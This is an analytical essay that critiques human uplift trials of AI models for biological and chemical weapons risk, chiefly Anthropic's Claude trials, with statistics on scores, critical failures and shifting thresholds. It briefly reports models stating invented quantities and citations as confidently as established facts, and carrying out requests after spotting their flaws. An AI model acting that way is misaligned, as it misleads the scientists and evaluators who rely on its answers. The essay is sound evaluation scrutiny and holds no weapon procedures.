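The percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts everyone whose notes did not mention trouble with safeguards. The suggested topics for those notes included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not refusals specifically, so someone who met a refusal and forgot to write about it would count as having had no difficulty. The figure also can't be a simple share of the participants, because it and the other percentages for the treatment arm all correspond to fractions of 77, and the whole study had only 57 people. Zhang probably counted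 some people several times, perhaps once for each task set.

The sorting of the notes also shows signs of error. The language model that sorted them recorded AI refusals for 25% of the treatment arm and 22% of the control arm, which had no AI.

Many of the questions concerned general laboratory methods or data analysis, which safeguards are supposed to allow. Some of the material did trigger safeguards, since two of the four models tested alone refused nearly everything on the long virology task. A better measure would use the message logs to count refusals on only the sensitive questions and check whether the participant still reached a correct answer.

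Refusals cannot have been a serious obstacle for most people, because the treatment arm scored four times as high as the control arm on questions about human pathogens. Scale Labs proposes that developers consider answering high-risk requests with plausible but incorrect information. The trial did not compare that approach with refusals, and a legitimate scientist might act on the incorrect information.

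## Anthropic's trials with individual participants, Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's trials are easier to interpret than Zhang's because each treatment arm had a single Claude model instead of a choice of several companies' products. The company published results between May 2025 and April 2026, as Claude models were becoming agents. But the participants, the deadlines and possibly the tools changed along with the models.

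### The planning trial of May 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked novices to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors who had up to two days to finish. The control arm had basic internet access, and two treatment arms also had a helpful-only Claude, either Opus 4 or the smaller Sonnet 4. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

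| Arm | Mean score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant in every arm wrote a plan with critical failures. Anthropic published the number of failures for each arm only as a chart, but later said that the plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the control arm's. The Sonnet 4 arm used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the released one.

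Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. With the control arm at 25%, a perfect score would have produced a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold that way. (Anthropic also set an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If it meant a gain of 80 points, that was out of reach too.)

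Opus 4 came in under the lower threshold, but not by a safe margin. Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, the standard error of each mean is about 0.043, and an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{0.63}{0.25}\times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{(0.043/0.63)^2+(0.043/0.25)^2}} \approx 1.7 \text{ to } 3.6$$

which includes 2.8. If the ± figures are confidence intervals, the range is wider still. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out meaningful help to people with basic technical training, and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

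This trial also has the fullest description of what participants could use. They had extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and the Research tools in Anthropic's app, Claude.ai. They could use any other software, but got no guidance or hints about tools. An agent was therefore available to the treatment arms as early as May 2025. Anthropic did not report how many people turned Research on, and without training some may never have tried it. The ratio of 2.53 therefore averages over an unknown mix of chatting with the model and delegating work to the agent.

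### From novices' plans to specialists' protocols

In Anthropic's next series of trials, biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had published. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which, as most recently described, has 96 points and 18 possible critical failures. With Opus 4, novices' plans scored 63% in the earlier series and specialists' protocols scored about 50% in this one. The two scores measure different things, so the lower one does not mean that the model helped specialists less.

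Anthropic published the first results in November, in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 followed in February, and the one for Mythos Preview in April.

| Model | People with the model | Time allowed | Mean score | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not reported | not reported | 0.403 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | not reported | 2 days | 0.498 | 8.36 |
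| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 0.668, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | in a chart only | 4.3 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two signs of danger: a mean score more than twice the control arm's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The ratio of mean scores was 1.97, which implies a control mean of about 0.34 across 11 people. If the control mean had been 0.33, the ratio would have been 2.02 and met the first criterion.

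The ratio also depended on the choice of control arm. Opus 4's ratio of 1.82 implies that its control arm, which had only two days, scored about 0.27. Against that arm, Opus 4.5 would have had a ratio of 2.4. Anthropic correctly compared each model with people who had the same number of days.

Three months later Anthropic restated the Opus 4.5 results as a mean score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures, without explaining the change. The mean score had fallen by 0.06 and the number of critical failures had also fallen slightly, so a revised rubric or a second round of grading seems more likely than a typing error. The Opus 4.6 score is 0.09 below the restated Opus 4.5 score, but 0.15 below the score in the earlier card.

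The mean score for Mythos Preview is uncertain. *Section 2*, an online summary that I would treat with care, gives one of two conflicting readings of the chart.

 

Two readings of the chart give different scores for the control arm. *Section 2* reports 0.27, along with 0.68 for the agent alone, and the other reading gives 0.37, along with 0.64 for people using Mythos Preview. They may refer to different groups, because the chart includes two control arms, one of them from the Opus 4.5 trial. The uplift ratio for people using Mythos Preview would be about 2.4 with a control score of 0.27 and 1.7 with 0.37.

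The evidence on critical failures is stronger. Anthropic confirms in the text of the Mythos Preview card that the mean was 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. It describes the improvement over the control arm as significant, but doesn't say the same of the improvement over Opus 4.6. With 10 people in one arm and 12 in the other, a gap of 2.3 would be statistically significant if individual counts had a standard deviation below about 2.6. A standard deviation that low is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the figure. The mean with Mythos Preview was only 1.3 lower than with Opus 4.5.

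This comparison also lacks the protection of random assignment. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 result in February, so the ten people in that arm did the task before the Mythos Preview results came out, and perhaps before the Mythos Preview arm began. The April card lists one control arm of six people beside both models. Anthropic did not report whether it recruited these six for the new trial or carried them over from the earlier one. If it carried them over, even the comparison with the control arm was not randomised.

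### How critical failures work

A protocol with even one of the 18 critical failures on Anthropic's list is unworkable.

A plan for a wheat trial, for example, could get the plot layout, irrigation, measurements and statistics right but specify a variety that cannot survive the local winter. If the choice of variety is worth 2 points out of 96, the plan would score 98% even though the crop would die.

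Long reports written by agents tend to score well on rubrics. But an agent that combines several sources may take a step from one method that is incompatible with the next step, and smooth prose makes the mismatch hard to notice. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview in separate sessions found that it favoured over-complicated approaches and stated speculation as confidently as established steps. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

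In another trial, ten biologists with doctoral-level training had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a novel threat using Mythos Preview with web search and extended thinking. Outside experts found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the participant introduced the fatal error by proposing an unworkable idea, which the model elaborated without questioning the premise. Anthropic described no control arm for this trial, so "uplift" here means the graders' opinion rather than a measured difference between two groups.

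How much safer is a model with an average of six critical failures than one with four? Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, estimated that a mean of four implies success about 2% of the time. That matches a Poisson distribution, which assumes that errors occur independently:

$$P(\text{no critical failures}) = e^{-4} \approx 0.018$$

At that rate, someone who made 35 independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one sound protocol, but would still have to recognise which one it was.

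The published counts suggest that the true chance was lower. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic also ran the agent alone five times, and each run had three to five critical failures. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, all five runs would fall in that range only about 5% of the time. More likely, nearly everyone fails the same few gates and has little trouble with others. Mowshowitz allows for this, noting that if some failures always happen, no attempt may ever succeed. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often participants failed each gate, without saying what the gates are.

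Even a protocol with no critical failures would not guarantee success, because, as Anthropic stresses, carrying out a perfect protocol is hard for experts. But the trials give participants no chance to learn from a failed experiment, and an expert might repair a protocol with two critical failures much more easily than one with nine. The number of critical failures is therefore a useful measure of how far a protocol is from workable, even when the chance of success is close to zero.

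### A threshold that moved

In February 2026 Anthropic lowered its threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, or 10% of the total. It said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it considered the lower number more representative of the obstacles people face in a laboratory. Two months later Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

The new threshold makes more sense, because a single critical failure is enough to make the whole attempt fail. But a company registers a threshold in advance so that it can't adjust the standard as results approach it, and Anthropic made this change when Opus 4.5 was already within about one failure of the old threshold. Anthropic also dropped the criterion of twice the control arm's score from the later cards. It could easily have reported results against both the old and the new thresholds.

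Anthropic also changed the trial's purpose. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it used the trial to test for its higher threshold at the time, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. The Mythos Preview card lists the trial under known weapons, which CB-1 covers. That fits the task better because the procedure is already published. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1 but applied the corresponding safeguards, so a different threshold would probably not have changed the protections on that model.

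### Which part of the gain came from tools

For the virology trials, Anthropic disclosed less about tools than it had for the planning trial.

| Trial | Search and research tools | Extended thinking | Guidance on using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, planning | yes, plus any software | yes | none |
| Opus 4.5, virology | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Opus 4.6, virology | not stated | not stated | not stated |
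| Mythos Preview, virology | yes | not stated | not stated |

All three later cards say that "most evaluations" used extended thinking, but not whether the virology trial did. None says whether participants could run code through the model or which harness they used. The helpful-only models came from earlier stages of training than the released models, and Anthropic relied on automated tests to judge that the two were comparable.

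In the two previous cards, Anthropic described giving models search and research tools for knowledge tests. In the Mythos Preview card in April, it added uplift trials to that sentence. Participants may already have had these tools in earlier trials, and Anthropic may only have started mentioning them. Participants in a separate trial with Opus 4.6 did have web search and extended thinking through Claude.ai. Alternatively, the Mythos Preview arm may have been the first virology arm with the tools, in which case the search tool explains some of the fall from 6.6 to 4.3.

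Subtracting the control arm's score doesn't solve this problem. It removes the effect of an extra day or an easier task, as long as the change affects both arms equally. Tools are available only to the treatment arm, so their effect stays in the result:

$$\text{change in uplift} = \text{model} + \text{tools} + \text{interaction} + \text{chance}$$

The interaction matters because a better model may make better use of the same tool. Suppose people score 40 with an old model and 45 when it can search, while they score 50 with a new model and 70 when it can search. Replacing the old model and adding search at the same time raises scores by 30 points. Search accounts for 5 of those points if the developer adds it first and 20 if the developer adds it last, and both answers are equally correct. Only a trial with all four combinations would show this interaction. With ten people per arm, it would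 need 40 participants, compared with 28 in the three human arms that Anthropic compared in April.

The total uplift may be all that matters when deciding whether to release a particular product. For products already on the market, it also matters how much of the gain came from the model and how much from its tools. If a better search tool produced most of the gain, a developer could raise the uplift from an older model just by upgrading its search, without releasing a new model or running another trial.

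The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show why these changes may not reflect a change in the model. Participants with the newer model scored lower and made one more critical failure on average. They had one day less, although the total working time was the same, and each arm had only ten people. In the separate Opus 4.6 trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours over three days writing reports on new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without, and Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Chance or the shorter deadline explains the lower virology score at least as well as a less capable model does. Chance or a longer deadline could also account for part of the improvement with Mythos Preview.

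Anthropic also ran the agent alone five times, giving Mythos Preview a harness with additional tools to find out whether poor prompting or too few tools had held participants back. The runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the participants' 4.3, and their scores ranged from the participants' median to their 83rd percentile, so about two of the twelve participants outscored the best run. Adding tools and removing the human user thus made little difference to the number of critical failures, at least with this model. Five runs of Opus 4.6 in the same harness would have required no new participants and would have shown how much the change of model contributed with the tools held constant.

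## Expert teams with Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, 2026

In Anthropic's virology trials, each biologist worked alone with the model. In June 2026, the company also tested Claude Mythos 5 with small teams, each including someone chosen for skill at using the model. The main question was whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having reached CB-1.

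Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is the same model with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports in the June system card that participants generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model with extended thinking, web search and research tools. The teams in one exercise, on a crop disease, used the finished model because the task was harmless and refusals were unlikely to interfere. Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly but expected them to be about equally capable. The helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive tasks, which would make the model look slightly less useful than it was.

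### Five teams writing threat scenarios

Five three-person teams each wrote a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled model user. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages of the plan. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control arm, and the ratings are the participants' own opinions. Anthropic also did not publish the number of gaps in each plan, which would have allowed a rough comparison with the critical failures in its earlier trials.

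Five failures out of five also leave a wide range of possibilities. If each team had a 45% chance of writing a sound plan, all five would still fail about one time in twenty, since

$$(1-0.45)^5 \approx 0.05$$

and that assumes the teams were independent. They may not have been, because all five settled on the same general class of agent. When results are correlated, $n$ teams carry only as much information as

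$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. At a correlation of 0.5, the five teams would count as 1.7. The model may have steered everyone towards the same idea, or any competent biologist might have started there. A single team with only the internet would have given some indication.

A separate group of experts, who red-teamed the model, graded their own scenarios as largely feasible. Their scenarios differed from the teams', so the contrast with the teams' plans may mean little. Still, I would give more weight to the outside reviewers, because people who have just spent hours on a plan are not its best judges.

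### Ten chemists working alone

Only the chemistry exercise had a control arm. Ten chemists with doctorates worked independently on a novel chemical threat, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic calls them non-experts, presumably because none specialised in weapons. They mostly rated the uplift as moderate, meaning they felt the model had filled in for expertise they lacked. The plans looked plausible on paper, but they relied on untested physics and had problems of scale that the model could not solve.

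Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but does not publish either group's scores, say whether it means statistical significance, or say whether it assigned the chemists at random. With seven chemists using the model and three working without it, statistical significance was only barely possible. On a one-sided rank test at the 5% level, the chemist with the model would have to score higher in at least 19 of the 21 possible pairings between the groups. If one control chemist had outscored three of the seven and the other two had come last, the result would have missed significance (p = 0.058).

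The chemists and the red-teamers found that the model gave quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, interpolated them or invented them. They could tell the difference only by working out the quantities again, which a chemist can do, but it takes time. Anthropic also observed that the model was more useful when the user had more expertise and put more effort into elicitation. Its remark that even non-experts benefited therefore applies to people with doctorates in chemistry and should not be extended to people who have never studied the subject.

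### Six pairs and a crop disease

The most striking result came from a defensive task. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group formed six pairs, each with a doctorate-level biologist and a dedicated model expert. The pairs had 16 hours to design a complete strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the task's subject. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent specialists graded the strategies.

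Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". It called the exercise the strongest sign of CB-2 capability in any single evaluation.

If all six teams were equally good and only luck separated them, generalists would take the top two places with probability

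$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{6}{2}} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.2$$

So the ranking gives no reason to think that the generalists were better, but Anthropic claimed only that the two groups had become about equal. The result is consistent with that claim, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the groups were equal. They could also do so if the specialists had kept an advantage. If team scores follow a bell curve, it would happen about 9% of the time with specialists half a standard deviation ahead on average, and about 3% of the time with specialists a full standard deviation ahead. The exercise is therefore fair evidence against a large remaining advantage but poor evidence against a modest one.

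It is harder to show that the model closed the gap. Let $S$ and $G$ be the average scores of specialists and generalists, with the subscript 1 for work with the model and 0 for work without it. Then

$$\text{gap closed by the model} = (S_0 - G_0) - (S_1 - G_1)$$

and the exercise measured only $S_1$ and $G_1$. No team worked without the model. World-leading experts would surely beat general microbiologists given a year, but 16 hours may be too short for deep knowledge to matter much, and a plan that has to cover everything from design to field use may reward breadth. Two or three pairs with only the internet would have tested this. The task was harmless, so safety was no reason to leave them out.

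The graders also estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, which would make the teams about 36 times as fast. If the graders meant one person's working days, the speedup is half that, because each team had two people.

Either way, the graders were estimating how long people would have taken to write a finished document that no human team wrote. A model can easily add ten pages of detail, and a grader who works out the human hours for those pages will count them all, even if a human team would have left most of them out and produced an equally good plan. Later results give more reason to doubt this estimate.

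### What the skilled model user changes

Developers want to know how capable a model is, but ordinary participants may not elicit its full capability. The novices in Zhang's study, for instance, often did worse than the models they were using. Pairing a biologist with a skilled model user improves elicitation. The result describes what a team can do with scientific expertise, skilled prompting and the model. It does not predict what the biologist would achieve working alone, and still less what a member of the public would.

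The role also adds a second person who can check calculations, keep track of time and raise objections, which might explain some of the team's success. To separate these effects, organisers would also need to test biologists working alone with the model and pairs working without it. Anthropic did not report who typed the requests, how the partners divided the work or how much they delegated to the agent.

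Anthropic believes that steering matters a great deal. In its experience, the best scientific results take substantial expertise in both the science and the model, and often repeated attempts as well. When users steered badly, it found that "capabilities rapidly diminished". It gave no measurements, but there is a plausible reason for the drop to be steep. Suppose a draft contains ten serious errors and the user catches each one with probability $c$. The chance that none survives is

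$$P(\text{no errors left}) = c^{10}$$

which is 35% for a user who catches nine errors in ten, 3% for one who catches seven, and 0.1% for one who catches half. A moderate difference in skill becomes a very large difference in the chance of a sound plan. The real chances will differ, because errors vary in difficulty and a user who spots one may go looking for others.

How much the need for good steering should reassure us depends on the attacker. A lone novice has no model expert to help him, so the team result probably overstates the danger for CB-1. The pairing is realistic for CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams, because a group with money and several scientists could recruit someone who is good with AI models far more easily than a world-leading virologist. Anthropic lists the need for good steering among its reasons for doubting that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, but I think it carries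 little weight there.

Anthropic expects that better prompting and a better harness would reduce two of the model's weaknesses, inventing citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Software could then do part of what the skilled user does now.

### Why Anthropic stopped short of CB-2

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Besides the crop exercise, the evidence that it might have crossed the threshold included a prediction task on unpublished biological sequences, in which Mythos 5 coped with misleading training data that had impaired earlier models. Several red-teamers also said independently that it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

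The company gave weak ideation and poor strategic judgement as the two main reasons for its decision. On ideation, the model reliably recombined and extended published work but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, and it tended to propose over-engineered designs. When it went beyond the literature, users needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. On strategy, the model tended to accept the user's framing and underestimated how errors add up over a long project. Deloitte testers noticed that it often detected a flaw in a request and then carried out the request anyway.

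These weaknesses hinder novel work, though perhaps less for a team than for an individual. A biologist can point out that a plan is too optimistic, and the model expert can ask for a simpler design. In the crop exercise, generalists with the model matched specialists despite both weaknesses, though that defensive task may have needed less originality than a novel weapon would.

Anthropic also noted that nobody had built or tested the designs, so it could not tell whether they would work. It added that AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests. The company knows this pattern best from software engineering and expects it to hold in biology.

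Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to let vetted scientists use the full model. It described the risk from novel weapons as low, "but higher than for any previous model".

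### The revised threshold

Anthropic (2026) had revised the wording of CB-2 only two weeks earlier, on 26 May, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, the earlier version focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the new one a clarification.

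The revision became more widely known in August, when Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as a shift from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic stated in the Risk Report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have come very close to crossing the threshold, so it is hard to regard the revision as a mere clarification.

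Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets out the conditions. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent doctoral graduates from top programmes. The model must enable the team to carry out the whole project, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "A small number" could mean hundreds, and "otherwise" means with no AI better than what existed in 2023.

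These definitions change what a trial has to measure. Under the old wording the relevant quantity was ordinary uplift, $G_1 - G_0$, and the question was whether it was large. Under the new one, generalists with the model must do at least as well as specialists without it, on a task that generalists could not manage by themselves:

$$G_1 \ge S_0 \quad\text{and}\quad G_0 < S_0$$

where the subscript 0 now stands for the tools of 2023. The crop exercise set a harder test than the first condition requires, because its specialists had Mythos 5 too. If generalists with the model match specialists with the model, and the model does not make specialists worse, then they also match specialists without it. The missing control arm leaves the second condition open. And a written strategy covers only the planning part of a project that the threshold follows all the way to deployment.

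There is a case for the new wording, because almost any good research tool gives significant help to a team of biologists, which made the old threshold vague and easier to cross every year. Replacing a specialist is a more definite event. But a weapons programme could also become more dangerous in other ways, such as by working ten times as fast with its existing specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable primary scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also accuses the company of having "moved some goalposts" on Mythos 5, but acknowledges that it took the danger very seriously when designing the safeguards.

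By his account, the August report breaks the risk of a novel attack into steps. Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then releases it, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. At the top of each range the product is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.002$$

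or 1 in 500 for each actor. The bottom of the ranges gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce. Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs too low, particularly the chance of accidental release, and objects that the odds of success should depend on how much the AI helps. They should, and this is where an uplift trial could contribute. A model that tripled an expert team's chance of success would triple the total, even if it never replaced a single specialist.

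### What Anthropic repeated and dropped

Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic kept the crop exercise and added a new group of testers, but did not list the scenario teams or the chemistry trial.

| Exercise | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Three-person scenario teams | 5 teams | not listed |
| Chemists working alone | 7 with the model, 3 without | not listed |
| Crop disease, in pairs | 3 specialist and 3 generalist teams | 2 specialist and 3 generalist teams |
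| Red teaming by outside or in-house experts | yes | yes |
| Red teaming by Anthropic's STEM Fellows | no | yes |

The September card no longer includes the only human exercise with a control arm. Anthropic says in the card that it may omit laborious tests such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. It also calls Mythos 5.1 its most capable model and says that it "advances the frontier", though it describes the gains in chemistry and biology as modest. Anthropic does not say whether it dropped the two trials because of those modest gains.

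When the crop exercise was repeated, the order reversed and the specialist teams finished marginally ahead. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, while specialists keep a modest edge because they notice technical details. For example, the specialists had spotted a trade-off between several protective genes that the model had not mentioned. Anthropic agreed with this conclusion, which also best fits both rounds, since the June round of six teams could not have ruled out a modest edge.

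Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The trial had no control arm, so their judgment is the closest thing to evidence of how they would have done unaided, and they gave it just after doing the work with the model's help.

The STEM Fellows, scientists on Anthropic's staff, tried to design a novel or enhanced threat under instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed substantially to the design, and the fellows reported that it challenged weak ideas, which the red-teamers had rarely seen in June. Reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows also needed their own knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Across all the red teaming, Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward. This observation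 supports Anthropic's view of steering, although nobody assigned people to steer well or badly.

Experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, the same rating they had given Mythos 5, and the third gave Mythos 5.1 a 0. No expert has given any Claude model a 4. With only three chemists, one person's score can move the average by more than a point. Their wide disagreement suggests that they used the model differently or understood the scale differently.

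*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2. It criticises how much the decision depends on subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts, and recommends that Anthropic recruit more. It objects more strongly that Anthropic disclosed no third-party review of the chemical and biological evidence, although outsiders had tested a version of the model for other risks. A reviewer with access to the individual scores and the unpublished plans could have checked Anthropic's interpretation of the evidence without publishing anything dangerous.

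In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in two new 16-hour scenarios, one in microbiology and one on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. Sixteen people took part in each scenario, which would make eight teams if they still worked in pairs. A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

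Thirteen participants in one scenario and fourteen in the other said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This could be true even if the work would have taken only three working days without it. The graders estimated that the reports written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for those written with another Claude model, Opus 5.5.

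The earlier estimate for the crop task was 72.5 days, about five times higher, even though the model was older and weaker. The estimate depends heavily on the task and probably on the graders, so the drop between June and November doesn't show that Claude became less useful. At best, the estimate can compare models on the same scenario. It also measures how much work a report represents, which is weak evidence of whether the plan would succeed, since a team can produce three weeks' worth of text in two days and still score 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

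Participants also had operational problems that Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. If so, a better harness might have raised the scores. The model's judgement remained weak. It cited literature only superficially related to the problem and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asks what result would have counted as reaching it. He doubts that this method will give advance warning of when someone will work out how to get past the models' weaknesses. Anthropic set a numerical benchmark for its earlier virology trials and later changed it. For the team exercises, it has published no score that would trigger the CB-2 threshold, so the decision depends heavily on judgement when results improve a little with each model.

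### Experts or novices

Most of the trials before 2026 recruited novices, while Anthropic's team exercises recruited people with doctorates. Some biosecurity researchers favour testing experts because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they benefit from a better model before novices do. If developers wait until novices succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for a year or more. Past attacks give some support for testing experts. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

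Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users involved had Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are weaker than the Mythos class. These cases show that people attempt biological misuse, but not whether experts or novices are the greater danger.

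The usual reply is that there are far more novices. What matters for risk is how many people with bad intentions there are in each group, and how much the model raises their chance of success:

$$\text{added risk} = N_{\text{novice}}\,\Delta s_{\text{novice}} + N_{\text{expert}}\,\Delta s_{\text{expert}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 such novices for every such expert. An early model raises the expert's chance of success from 1% to 3% and each novice's from zero to one in a million. The expert then contributes 0.02 to the total, and the novices together contribute 0.001. A later model raises the expert's chance to 5% and each novice's to one in 10,000, so the expert contributes 0.04 and the novices 0.1. These figures are invented, but the order of events doesn't depend much on them. Experts are the larger danger while novices have almost no chance of success, but a small increase in each novice's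 chance can then make novices the larger danger.

Those who worry about novices also dispute how much training an attacker needs. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the importance of tacit knowledge with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb without AI. The case shows that inexperience does not always stop a determined person, but one success in chemistry is limited evidence about biology, where Active Site's novices mostly failed at the harder laboratory tasks.

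On balance, I find the argument for testing experts first persuasive, but it is a poor reason to stop testing novices, because expert trials cannot show when the risk from novices begins to grow. Experts also vary more than novices and are harder to recruit, so a decision about a frontier model can rest on results from only six biologists or three chemists.

Anthropic already applies CB-1 safeguards to these models, and a high score in a novice trial would not change them, so the company has less reason to run such trials than it once had. But the safeguards exist because novices might gain a great deal without them, and Anthropic has published no measurement of that gain for any Mythos-class model.

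## What developers report about the tools participants had

Few developers besides Anthropic have published human uplift trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, listed the trials that each of seven companies had reported. It listed one for Anthropic, the planning trial with Claude Opus 4, and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI.

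That was a little harsh on OpenAI, which had published the GPT-4 study in 2024 and its trial of ChatGPT agent in the same month as the list. The Institute was probably counting only what companies had reported about their newest models by then.

The Institute's entry for Anthropic also leaves out some of the tools participants had. The Institute recorded the size of the groups, the two-day limit, the firms that supplied the participants and the consultancy that graded the plans. For the treatment arm, it recorded only access to "Claude with safeguards removed", although Anthropic had disclosed that these participants also had extended thinking and research tools. Anyone relying on the list would think participants were just chatting with a model, when they had an agent available.

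### OpenAI's cards in 2026

OpenAI's later system cards mention trials with people but report no new ones. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI treats its models as High capability in biology and chemistry mainly because of four question sets. It ran these "in addition to red-teaming, external testing and previous wet-lab uplift studies" but does not identify the studies. The Los Alamos and Active Site trials would fit that description, but most of the OpenAI models in them were at least a year old by then.

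OpenAI adds in both cards that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. The models are already rated High, and OpenAI has separate tests for Critical, so a trial could presumably only lower the rating. OpenAI put the safeguards in place first and left the trial for later, as METR recommended. This order also gives OpenAI little reason to hurry the trial.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI offers only to vetted organisations and has trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI ran six risk tests on it, all without participants. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the next version, lists eight biological tests, none of them a trial with participants. Only approved scientists can use the product, so a trial with novices would be irrelevant. A trial with scientists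 would still be relevant because they get a model that refuses less than the public ones.

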